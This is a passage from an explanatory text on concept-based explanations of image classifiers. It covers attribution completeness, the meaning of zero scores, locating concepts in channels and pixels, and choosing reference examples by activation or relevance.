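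In the zebra example, the reconstruction is perfect and the fidelity error is 0. But the additivity error is 1 for all three rules, because the output is 1, while the scores add up to 2 under insertion and 0 under each of the other two rules.

The paper bounds both parts:

fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

additivity error ≤ M × √E[‖v‖⁴]

L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. M limits how fast the gradient of γ can change, so it measures curvature. ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of concept amounts.

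The second bound requires the gradient to change smoothly. At the ceiling in the zebra example, the gradient jumps from 1 to 0, so no finite M exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The same problem generally arises when ReLUs lie between the concepts and the output, as they do for the earlier layers of many image classifiers.

### How loose the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50, using 25,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three random seeds. They fitted the concepts on half the photographs and measured the errors on the other half. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, both just before the final layer and one step earlier, where the activations still form a map of 49 positions. The network is affine from either point onward.

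Four of the methods had affine decoders. As the theory predicts, their scores added up to the output for the reconstruction, with an additivity error below 0.00002. But the fidelity error for the predicted class was about 6 logit points, so the reconstruction's logit was typically several points away from the network's own.

Training new functions to predict the output from the same concept amounts reduced the error by at most about 9%. This suggests that most of the missing information was not in the concepts, although a function the researchers didn't try might have recovered more.

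The fidelity bound was about four times the actual error before the final layer and about ten times the actual error one step earlier. The bound is for the worst case, where every reconstruction error lies in the direction that affects the output most. The actual errors lay in many directions, most of which affected the output less. At the earlier point, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when the network averaged over the map.

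The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder, which made the attribution bound almost useless. The bound allowed errors of about 1,700 to 2,700 points, several hundred times the actual errors. The researchers had to estimate M by sampling, which can only underestimate it. The decoder also contained ReLUs, so a finite M may not exist even though the estimate was finite.

The measured additivity errors are more useful than the bound. With 50 concepts before the final layer, they were 2.4 for insertion, 4.5 for occlusion and 0.09 for gradient-times-input. The gradient-times-input error is probably small because these scores add up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases, and the biases in this decoder may have had little effect. In the zebra example, however, the bias creates the ceiling, and gradient-times-input misses the entire output.

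Adding more concepts improved the reconstruction, but the attribution error for insertion barely changed. A better reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily give better scores when the decoder is nonlinear. Analysts can check the scores by adding them to the baseline and comparing the total with the network's output, which is easy and doesn't require a bound.

### Concepts whose scores add up by construction

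Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, treats concepts as subspaces and avoids the fidelity error by keeping whatever the concepts don't cover.

MCD first collects the activation vectors from every position in a set of images and groups them by *sparse subspace clustering*, which expresses each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be built from one another, so they end up in the same cluster. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster, which span the concept's subspace. Finally, MCD adds the *orthogonal complement*, the subspace of all directions perpendicular to every concept.

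Together, the subspaces fill the whole activation space, so we can write any activation vector φ as a sum of parts, one for each subspace. If w is the vector of weights for a class, then

φ · w = Σ φˡ · w

where φˡ is the part of φ in subspace l. Each term φˡ · w is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up to the logit minus the bias.

For example, take the grass direction (1, 0, 1) and the muzzle direction (0, 2, 1) from the section on changing concepts. The direction (−2, −1, 2) is perpendicular to both, so it is the complement. Suppose a photograph produces the activations (3, 3, 9) and the class weights are (−1, 1, 1). Without a bias, the logit is −3 + 3 + 9 = 9, and it divides like this:

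| Part | Activations | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units of grass | (5, 0, 5) | 7.1 | 0 |
| 2 units of muzzle | (0, 4, 2) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Complement | (−2, −1, 2) | 3.0 | 3 |
| Total | (3, 3, 9) | | 9 |

The length measures how strongly the concept is present, so grass ranks first even though it contributes nothing. The complement contributes 3 of the 9 points, and nobody has identified what it represents.

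This division is unique only if none of the subspaces overlaps with the space that the others span together. The paper makes the weaker assumption that no two subspaces overlap. Three different lines in a plane satisfy that assumption, but we could divide a vector in the plane among them in many ways.

Completeness in MCD is weak evidence that the concepts are good. If we replaced grass and muzzle with two meaningless directions, the complement would change to fill the remaining space, and the scores would still add up to 9. Kůr and colleagues show that MCD's completeness is a special case of their affine result, where the reconstruction is perfect. The share of the logit that comes from the concepts rather than the complement is more informative.

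MCD can also divide the class weights w, instead of the activations, among the subspaces. This gives a score for the whole class and a measure of how much of the classifier the concepts cover. Like the contributions, these scores apply only to layers connected to the output by linear steps alone. Chormai and colleagues' virtual layer, from the previous section, extends the idea to earlier layers, but it needs a propagation rule and perpendicular subspaces.

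### Making the subspaces recognisable

Scores that add up are of little use if people can't tell what the concepts are. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a variant of MCD called HU-MCD. It keeps MCD's scoring but finds the concepts in image segments produced by the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects and their parts.

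Each segment has to pass through the network separately, which raises the problem ACE has with its constant filler. HU-MCD sends a mask through the layers along with the image, so the network ignores activations that come only from outside the segment. It leaves the first layer unmasked, which keeps a narrow band of context around the segment and preserves its shape. HU-MCD then clusters the segments and finds a subspace for each cluster, as MCD does.

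The researchers showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. A set of example images represented each concept. These are the results for ten ImageNet classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Method | Correct answers | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

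People found half of MCD's concepts recognisable but had trouble telling them apart, because the concepts for a class often looked alike. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MCD, since the researchers required at least five concepts for every class, which could have split some concepts into near-duplicates. They also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised the averages. Even so, the gap between 31% and 70% is large, and both methods have scores that add up, so completeness doesn't guarantee recognisable concepts.

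HU-MCD also matched or outperformed both alternatives in deletion and insertion tests. But it uses segments, and when a segment passes through the network alone, the contributions add up to the logit for that segment. These logits need not add up to the logit for the whole photograph. In one example, the concepts covered only 0.66 of the class weights, so about a third remained in the complement.

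### What a score of zero means

People may be most likely to overread a score of zero, because it seems to show that the network ignores a concept. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify importance measures by what a score of zero would establish. Their definitions are written for input features but also apply to concept amounts, which are inputs to the rest of the network.

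They distinguish three ways an output can fail to depend on a feature. A feature is *globally* null if changing it never affects the output, whatever the other features are. It is *locally* null if changes near the current input have no effect, and *pointwise* null if the derivative at that input is zero. Global nullity implies local nullity, which implies pointwise nullity, but neither implication holds in reverse. In the zebra example, stripes are locally null because small changes leave the total above the ceiling, but they are not globally null.

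A concept that is globally null gets a zero from the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients. But a zero from any one of these methods does not prove that a concept is globally null, because gradients and occlusion test only some of the possible changes, while Shapley values and integrated gradients take averages in which positive and negative effects can cancel.

For a constructed example of cancellation, suppose that

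y = 1 + 6m + 2g − 4gm

where m is the amount of muzzle, g is the amount of grass, and both are 1. Grass raises the output by 2 when the muzzle is absent and lowers it by 2 when the muzzle is present. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, and so is its integrated gradient, because the slope falls steadily from 2 to −2 along the path. Yet insertion gives grass a score of 2, and occlusion gives it −2. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common in practice.

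The total Sobol index of grass in this example is 0.08, not 0. The index is an average of variances, so nothing can cancel. If the index is exactly zero, no amount of the concept between zero and its current value affects the output, whatever the fading of the other concepts. So although Sobol indices hide the direction of an effect, their zero is the most informative of those discussed here:

| Score of zero | What it establishes | Why the concept may still matter |
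|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Very small changes have almost no effect | The output may have reached a ceiling |
| TCAV | Slightly more of it raises the logit for no image in the class | It may lower the logit for all of them |
| Occlusion | Removing it alone has no effect | Another concept may replace it |
| Insertion | Adding it alone has no effect | It may work only in combination |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | Its effects average to zero | Positive and negative effects may cancel |
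| LRP-0 (in a ReLU network) | Its amount or its gradient is zero | The output may have reached a ceiling |
| Total Sobol index | Fading it has no effect, however much we fade the others | Larger amounts may have an effect |

Raskutti and colleagues found ceilings in a real network too. They explained its predictions for ten pictures of a handwritten zero, five of which it classified with very high confidence and five with very low. For the confident predictions, every pixel's gradient was close to zero, and so was the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients still highlighted the digit, because the gradient was large in the middle of the path. A gradient score for a concept could likewise vanish where the evidence is strongest, especially if analysts differentiate the probability instead of the logit.

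A concept that is globally null in the network can still be informative in the data, which is why ConceptSHAP assigned some of the credit to species in the model that classified animals only by colour.

The opposite can happen with duplicates. Suppose two concepts always have the same value and the output is their average. Neither adds information once we know the other, so either one would be redundant under a statistical test. But the network uses both, and each has a gradient of 0.5, so each would count as relevant under a gradient method, and both calculations would be correct. Raskutti and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not benchmark methods against one another unless a zero is meant to show the same thing in each.

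## Where a concept is

A score measures how much a concept matters but not where it is. We can locate a concept such as stripes in the network, by finding which channels encode it, or in the photograph, by finding which pixels show it. In both cases, the place where the concept is present may differ from the place where the network uses it.

### Matching channels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked for concepts in single channels. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

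To compare a channel with a concept, they record the channel's activations at every position in every image and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. The score is the overlap between these pixels, M, and the labelled pixels, L, known as *intersection over union*:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

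The sums run over the images. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept with the highest IoU.

This threshold is low. If a channel highlights 1,000 pixels and the concept also covers 1,000, they need to share only 77. But high scores are often impossible because each channel highlights so few pixels. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and the channel highlights 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05, even if every highlighted pixel falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks compare.

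In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, individual channels match many more distinct concepts than random directions do, so a match tells us something about the channel. The researchers showed this by randomly rotating the layer's activation space, so that each new "channel" mixed all 256 old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer contains exactly the same information.

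*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. It also argues that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for that concept.

### Concepts spread over several channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the network has concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must share channels. They therefore learn a weight for every channel and predict which pixels show the concept from the weighted combination:

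M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation map of channel k, and 1[…] is 1 wherever the activation exceeds the channel's threshold Tₖ and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if this number is above 0.5. Network Dissection corresponds to giving one channel a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

On new images, combinations of channels outperformed the best single channel on average, and for some colours they were up to four times as good. To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest weights and retrained. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, average performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the 16-channel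 version as one of its baselines.

This is compatible with the rotation test. A single channel is a much better detector than a random direction, but a direction fitted to the concept is usually better still. The weights come from training a classifier, so, as with classifier-based CAVs, a large weight doesn't prove that the channel encodes the concept.

### Testing groups of channels

Neither method shows whether later layers use what the channels encode. Also, when analysts score hundreds of channels, some will look relevant by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses both problems with CUTTIE, a statistical procedure that tests whether a group of channels carries information about the true outcome that the rest of the layer lacks.

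Testing one channel at a time would miss duplicates, because neither carries information that the other lacks. CUTTIE therefore arranges the channels in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, groups of correlated channels below it and single channels at the bottom. It starts at the top and tests smaller groups only if the group that contains them passes. A group C passes if

p × M / |C| ≤ α

where p is the p-value of its test, M is the number of channels in the layer, |C| is the number in the group, and α is the accepted probability of making even one false discovery. With 32 channels and α = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a pair 0.0031 and a single channel 0.0016.

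Each test predicts the outcome and the group's scores from the rest of the layer, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The scores can be activations or relevances from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). If a group passes with activations, it encodes information about the outcome, whether or not the network uses that information. If it passes with relevances, the network also uses the group, and does so differently for different classes.

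The researchers checked this on simulated DNA. They inserted 32 short patterns, or *motifs*, into random sequences and built a network with one channel for each motif. Sixteen motifs affected the outcome, but the network used only eight of these, along with eight that had no effect. With enough data, CUTTIE found all 16 informative channels when applied to activations, and when applied to relevances it found only the eight informative channels that the network used. The rate of false discoveries stayed close to 5%. Choosing the channels with the highest average relevance included a wrong one in almost every run, even though the researchers had specified how many to choose.

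In another simulation, pairs of motifs nearly always occurred together. CUTTIE found almost every pair even with 200 sequences, but it needed 2,000 to 4,000 to detect the single channels reliably.

They then applied the procedure to a network that predicts the accessibility of zebrafish DNA sequences in 12 cell types. Using relevances, CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 channels in the five convolutional layers. Many of them responded to known motifs. One channel, whose relevance was specific to the endoderm, matched the motif of GATA2, a protein with a known role in that tissue. These matches are encouraging because the network received no information about motifs in training. However, the error guarantee covers only the selection of channels, not their interpretation.

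Someone auditing a model would want to find shortcuts, such as the eight motifs that the network used even though they had no effect on the outcome. CUTTIE is designed to leave these out because it tests for information about the true outcome, not the network's prediction. A channel can still pass if its motif tends to occur with an informative one. When some of the shortcuts occurred together with informative motifs that the network ignored, CUTTIE selected those shortcuts.

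### Three maps of the same concept

We can locate a concept in a photograph by drawing a map from its activations, its amount, or its relevance.

An *activation map* shows the value of a channel at each position in the layer, and is enlarged to the size of the photograph. For a concept that is a direction, the map shows the weighted sum of the channels at each position instead. The map is bright where the layer detects the concept.

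A *concept attribution map*, which Fel and colleagues introduced with CRAFT, highlights the pixels that determine the amount of the concept. CRAFT finds the concept amounts u of a new image by solving

minimise ½‖a − uVᵀ‖² with u ≥ 0

where a is the vector of activations and V contains the concept directions. To trace u back to the pixels, we need to know how it changes with a. The solver takes many steps, and differentiating through all of them would be slow. *Implicit differentiation* avoids this by using the conditions that any solution must meet. If we write these conditions as F(u, a) = 0, they must still hold after a small change in a, which gives

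∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

For example, take the grass direction (1, 0, 1) and the muzzle direction (0, 2, 1) from the section on changing concepts. As long as both concepts are present, the solution is

grass = (5a₁ − 2a₂ + 4a₃) / 9

muzzle = (−a₁ + 4a₂ + a₃) / 9

The activations (5, 4, 7) give 5 units of grass and 2 of muzzle, as before. Increasing the second activation by 0.9 adds 0.4 units of muzzle and removes 0.2 units of grass. Dividing these changes by 0.9 gives the derivatives with respect to that activation. Multiplying the derivatives for all the activations by those of the activations with respect to the pixels shows how each pixel affects the amount of muzzle, and any gradient-based attribution method can turn this into a map. Methods that alter the image and measure the effect don't need the derivatives, because they can solve for u again after each change.

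A *conditional heat map* from CRP, described in the section on relevance, shows which pixels the concept's share of a class logit comes from.

The St Bernard from the section on relevance makes the differences clear. The head has a value of 2 and the body 1, and the muzzle channel computes 2 × head − body = 3. The weight of this channel is 2 in the St Bernard logit, and we can suppose that it is −1 in the logit for "tabby cat". For the attribution map, we treat the channel's activation as the amount of the concept and multiply each input by its gradient:

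| Map of the muzzle | Head | Body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map | one value for the whole photograph | | 3 |
| Concept attribution map | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Conditional heat map, "St Bernard" | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Conditional heat map, "tabby cat" | −4 | 1 | −3 |

Only the conditional heat map depends on the class we explain. The other two maps don't use a class score, so they can't show whether the muzzle is evidence for or against any class. CRAFT does get its concepts from images that the network assigns to one class, but once the concepts are extracted, each one's map is the same whichever class we explain.

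The last two rows differ in sign and size but have the same pattern. This can also happen in real networks such as ResNet-50, which averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions before weighting it. With LRP-0 in the layers above, the conditional maps of such a channel can therefore differ between classes only in strength and sign. VGG-16 has a separate weight for each position, so the class can also change the pattern.

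Achtibat and colleagues combine conditional maps into a *concept atlas*. They divide the photograph into small regions and label each with the concept most relevant there. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the atlas showed "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and two "dots" concepts on most of the upper body. "Red spot" was also the second most relevant concept on part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe that would be easy to overlook in an ordinary heat map.

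### Buttons on laptops and remote controls

The first section described four VGG-16 channels with similar activations but different relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found them by comparing all the channels of a late layer. They chose images that represented each channel well and measured the cosine similarity between two channels' activations on these images. One cluster contained channels for typewriter and laptop keys, telephone dials, remote control buttons, and roof shingles seen at an angle.

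Someone who saw only these similarities might merge the channels into a single "button" concept to simplify the explanation. To find out whether that would be right, the researchers examined channels 7, 94, 357 and 446. They took a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, and computed the activation map and the conditional heat map of each channel for the correct class. Within each photograph, the activation maps were partly similar, but the relevance differed:

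| Channel | Typical images | For "remote control" | For "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | mostly positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | a mixture of round and angular keys | none | weakly negative or none |

Channel 446 responded to both objects but mattered to neither prediction. It turned out to be highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

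The network therefore appears to use small differences between these channels to tell similar objects apart, and merging the channels would have hidden this. However, the comparison changes both the photograph and the class, so explaining both classes on one photograph would show more clearly how much of the reversal is due to the class alone.

### A map for presence, a score for use

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives each concept a map of where it is present, which is the same for every class, and a score for how much the network uses it, which depends on the class. Like TCAV, the method starts from example pictures that a person has chosen. It computes the CAV as a difference of averages and then averages it over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel.

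The map is the weighted sum of the channels at each position, with negative values set to zero. De Santis and colleagues rescale it using typical values from the random pictures and from the examples, so 0 roughly matches a random picture and 1 a good example of the concept. The map also helps to check the CAV. If the map for "stripes" highlights the grass around a zebra, the CAV has captured the wrong thing.

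To compute the score, they apply integrated gradients to the layer's activations, which divides the class logit among all channels and positions. They keep the positive contributions and rescale them, so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rises most above the baseline. The score for concept c is then

score = Σ over positions [map × Σᵢ pᵢ × IGᵢ]

where IGᵢ is the rescaled contribution of channel i at that position, and pᵢ is the channel's weight for the concept, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A contribution counts fully only if it comes from a channel that is strongly associated with the concept, at a position where the map is bright. In one photograph, a network had mistaken an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

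These scores don't add up to the logit. "Car" and "wheel" can both receive credit for the same activations, and De Santis and colleagues warn against summing their scores. They don't discuss a related risk. Fong and Vedaldi found that many channels help to encode several concepts, so a concept may get credit for what another concept contributed through a shared channel at the same place. The method also discards negative contributions, so it would miss the keyboard channel's evidence against the remote control.

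The researchers tested the method on networks that classified zebras, taxis and cucumbers, in a variation on Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They tagged between 0% and 100% of the training pictures with a "Z", "T" or "C". They measured each network's accuracy on pictures with the wrong tag, because this accuracy should fall if the network relies on the tags. For cucumbers, the score of the cucumber fell along with the accuracy, while the score of the misleading "T" tag rose. TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags in most of these networks, because it ignores the size of the effect.

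The network trained only on tagged pictures labelled everything without a "T" or a "C" as a zebra. It ignored the "Z" tag, so the tag's score of almost zero was correct. The absence of the other two tags decided the prediction, but a map cannot highlight an absent concept, because it has no location.

### What the background contributes

Knowing where relevance comes from is especially useful for models that locate objects. In *segmentation*, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and in *object detection* it draws a box around each object. An ordinary heat map for either task often looks much like the predicted outline or box, so it adds little. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapted CRP to these tasks. The backward pass starts from all the pixels assigned to the class for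 segmentation, and from the class logit of one box for detection.

They then measure how much of a concept's relevance comes from the background:

context score = positive relevance outside the object / all positive relevance

The score is an average over several images. A score of 0 means all the positive relevance comes from the object, and 1 means it all comes from the surroundings.

The context score depends on which map is used to compute it. In a photograph of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin responded to all of them. If we use the activation map to explain why the network detected one particular giraffe, the skin of the others counts as background and the context score is too high. A map of the channel's relevance within its own layer concentrates on the right giraffe but is coarse. The conditional heat map, which traces relevance back to the pixels, concentrates on it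 more precisely.

To check the scores, the researchers replaced or blended the background with noise or plain colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. These are the results for four networks:

| Map behind the context score | Correlation with measured change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional heat map | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.20 |
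| Activation map | 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.40 |

Activation maps rank the concepts almost as well but greatly overstate the role of the background. Following the relevance all the way to the pixels adds only a small improvement. The test also favours relevance somewhat, because it measures the change in relevance rather than in the network's output.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. When the object detector YOLOv6 detected a frisbee, some of the relevant concepts were features of dogs. Painting the dog out of one picture stopped the network from detecting the frisbee. Setting the dog concepts to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. So the network uses dogs as evidence for frisbees, although the small drop suggests that it usually relies more on other features.

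In the same detector, removing background concepts related to people affected the detection of surfboards more than removing those related to surfboards affected the detection of people. This fits the training data, in which 97% of pictures with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5% of pictures with a person contained a surfboard.

A channel can also belong to the object for one class and to the background for another. One channel responded to a wave-like texture in the feathers of birds, the blankets on beds and the water around boats. A context score therefore applies to a concept for a particular class.

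### How precisely a map can locate a concept

Activation maps from late layers are coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions, so in a photograph 224 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail, so it still can't separate an eye from the fur around it if both fall within the same square. Fully connected layers have no positions and therefore no activation maps, but conditional heat maps still work for them.

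Pixels outside the square can also affect the activation. Its *receptive field*, the part of the photograph that can affect it, grows with every convolutional layer. In a late layer, the receptive field is much larger than the square and can cover most of the image. A channel may therefore respond at the position of a dog's head because of something beside the head. The activation map shows where in the layer the channel responds, but not which pixels caused the response.

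Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields and more spatial positions. De Santis and colleagues got finer maps of church pews from earlier layers, but those layers barely recognised cars. Analysts often have to choose between a layer that locates a concept precisely and one that represents it well.

Maps that continue to the pixels avoid this choice, but their fine detail depends on the method that produces it, so a sharp outline is not evidence that the map is accurate. CRAFT's examples use Grad-CAM, which weights the activation maps of a convolutional layer, so the resulting maps have that layer's resolution. The detail in a conditional heat map depends on the propagation rule, as explained in the section on relevance.

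De Santis and colleagues expect location to be less reliable in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. So the activations for one patch can encode information from another part of the image.

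## What a concept is

For a photograph of an alligator, one channel of VGG-16 had the second-highest relevance in its layer, about 5% of the total. A map could show that this relevance came from the animal's back, but a person couldn't tell from the score or the map whether the channel detects scales, grey skin or something else. People also need examples or words that convey what the channel stands for.

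With TCAV, the user defines the concept in advance by choosing example pictures, but ACE and CRAFT extract directions that have no names. ACE illustrates each direction with the image segments in its cluster, and CRAFT uses the crops with the highest coefficients, which measure how much of the concept each crop contains. CRP usually explains channels that the network already has, and illustrates them with *reference examples* from a dataset. With ACE, CRAFT and CRP, a person therefore has to work out what a handful of pictures have in common, and the answer depends heavily on which pictures the method selects.

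### Selecting images by activation

Channels are usually illustrated with *Activation Maximization*, which looks for the inputs that activate a channel most. Some versions create an image from scratch by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the activation. The results tend to look abstract, and Achtibat and colleagues cite user studies in which people found them harder to interpret than real photographs. Other versions rank the images in a dataset by how much they activate the channel and show the top few.

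A channel has an activation at every position, so ranking the images requires a single number for each. There are two common criteria:

- Sum: T(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x)
- Maximum: T(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ(x)

Here zᵢ(x) is the channel's activation at position i for image x. Suppose one photograph has an activation of 2 at 40 positions, another has an activation of 9 at a single position, and both have 0 everywhere else. The first ranks higher by the sum (80 against 9) and the second by the maximum (9 against 2). Ranking by the sum therefore favours images with textures and repeated objects, while ranking by the maximum favours images with a single strong response.

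The wrong criterion can produce misleading examples. One VGG-16 channel mattered most for classes such as "scuba diver" and "tiger shark". For this channel, the sum selected maritime scenes, but the maximum selected mostly dogs' legs with long fur. For another channel, which the network used to recognise bow ties, the maximum selected ties and the sum selected round, orange things. Water covers much more of a photograph than a bow tie does, but analysts can't use that difference to choose a criterion until they know what the channel detects.

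### Selecting images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues propose *Relevance Maximization*, which ranks images by how much the channel mattered to a prediction. It replaces the activations in the two criteria with relevances:

- Sum: T(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)
- Maximum: T(x) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

As in the section on relevance, θ contains the conditions for the backward pass, including the class to explain, which is by default the true class of each image.

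Activation Maximization and Relevance Maximization can select different images because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂) from two channels. For one photograph, the channels have activations of 6 and 7, so the unit's sum is −1 and its output is 0. For another, they have activations of 3 and 1, so the output is 2. Activation Maximization ranks the first photograph higher for channel 1, although the activation of 6 does not affect the unit's output. If the unit has a relevance of 2 for the second photograph, LRP-0 assigns channel 1 a relevance of (3/2) × 2 = 3, so Relevance Maximization ranks that photograph higher.

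In real networks, activation and relevance are related but not interchangeable. Within one channel of a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and average relevance was only 0.11. For one strongly activating neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance across images was 0.55.

Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 shows what this can change. The images that activated it most contained spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that it encodes thin white strokes. The images in which it was most relevant mostly contained written characters. Both descriptions are correct, since letters consist of strokes, but only the relevance examples show that the network often uses the channel to detect text. (This helped the researchers trace a watermark that the network relied on, a case that a later section describes.)

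The channel from the alligator photograph is more confusing. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the images selected by relevance were mostly grey. The channel responds to a coarse pattern, which the network seems to use mainly for reptiles rather than fruit. The photograph that activated the channel most showed an ambulance, and 26 other channels in the layer had more relevance for that photograph.

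In a network's first layer, analysts can check such descriptions against the weights. Two channels of a bird classifier responded strongly to green, but the relevance examples for one of them were yellow. Both channels had large positive weights for green, but one had negative weights for red and the other had negative weights for blue. Yellow in a digital image is a mixture of red and green with little blue, so the channel with negative weights for blue does respond to yellow, as the relevance examples suggested. Activation Maximization didn't show this because it selected the most intense greens.

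Achtibat and colleagues also compared the selected images across the layers of VGG-16. Switching between the sum and the maximum generally changed the relevance examples less than the activation examples. This helps in practice because analysts don't know the size of a concept in advance. But stable examples can still mislead, so the check against the weights is better evidence, even though it covers only two channels in a layer where weights are easy to read.

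### Different examples for different classes

A channel's relevance depends on the class we explain, so its relevance examples do too. For "puma", channel 361 is relevant because of the animal's whiskers, and for "spider web" because of the web. Its activation examples don't depend on the class.

The main argument for class-specific examples is that they show what the channel contributed to the prediction being explained. Someone who wants to know why a network recognised a puma learns more from images of whiskers than from images of letters. Class-specific examples can also make a shared property easier to see. One channel's most relevant images showed a confusing variety of objects. When the researchers selected examples separately for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", the berries, the stripes on the vehicles and the fleshy growths on the hens' heads were all red.

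Analysts could instead take the images of one class and rank them by activation. But this ranking can mislead when an active channel counts against the class, as the keyboard channel did for the remote control.

The disadvantage is that a channel no longer has a single description. VGG-16 has 512 channels in a late layer and 1,000 classes, so fully cataloguing that layer could require 512,000 sets of examples. The examples also depend on the propagation rule, because the relevance scores do. And they leave out inputs that activate the channel strongly but rarely matter in the dataset. Such inputs might matter when someone uses the network elsewhere, and a person who has seen only examples of letters wouldn't expect the channel to respond to whiskers.

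Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of examples. This seems right, because activation examples show what a channel responds to, and relevance examples show how the network uses that response.

### What else is in the picture

A reference example usually contains much more than the concept. In one set, the channel was responding to the stripes on a bird's breast and the hair-like trails of sparks, but the researchers were drawn to a bright red spot on the bird's head and a blue spark from a drill.

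To avoid such mistakes, they crop each image to the receptive field of the most active or relevant position. They then compute a conditional heat map and black out the pixels whose heat map values fall below a threshold, such as 40% of the maximum, leaving only the part of the image that caused the response.

Cropping can't isolate what a channel detects if every image in the dataset shares several properties. In a collection of bird photographs, the top examples for a channel may all show the same species, with the same spots, colours and beak. Adding images from ImageNet revealed that one channel detected small dots and another red spots. The apparent meaning of a channel therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

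### Units with several meanings

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to things that have nothing obvious in common, and *monosemantic* if it has a single meaning. An introductory article by AISafety.info describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, apparently without detecting any feature that cats and cars share. The channel for red, by contrast, responds to many objects because they share one property. In practice the two kinds of unit can be hard to tell apart, because people may have missed the common property.

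Polysemantic units make reference examples less reliable. If cats activate a neuron slightly more than cars do, the top eight images may all show cats, and viewers won't see that it also responds to cars. One remedy is to collect many more examples, group them by similarity and show some from each group.

*PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) goes further and splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, each with one meaning. It separates the meanings by the *circuit* behind each one, which consists of the units in earlier layers that are relevant to the neuron's response. If a neuron detects both cats and cars, for example, units for fur and ears might account for its response to a cat, and units for wheels and windows for its response to a car. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, this method separated the meanings better than methods based on the neuron's activations. This result depends on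 how CLIP, the model used for the evaluation, measures the similarity of images' content.

Splitting a neuron this way makes it easier to describe but doesn't change what later layers receive. If a cat and a car both give the neuron an activation of 5, the next layer gets a 5 in both cases and needs other neurons to tell them apart. Class-specific relevance examples separate meanings by how later layers use the neuron, whereas PURE separates them by what caused the response. The two methods could give different results, for instance if the network used both meanings as evidence for the same class.

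The size of a neuron's activation may also carry some of the meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) compared changing a neuron only within a range of activations with masking it completely. The range-based changes affected the target concept but did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's overall performance than masking did. If this holds widely, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only part of what it encodes.

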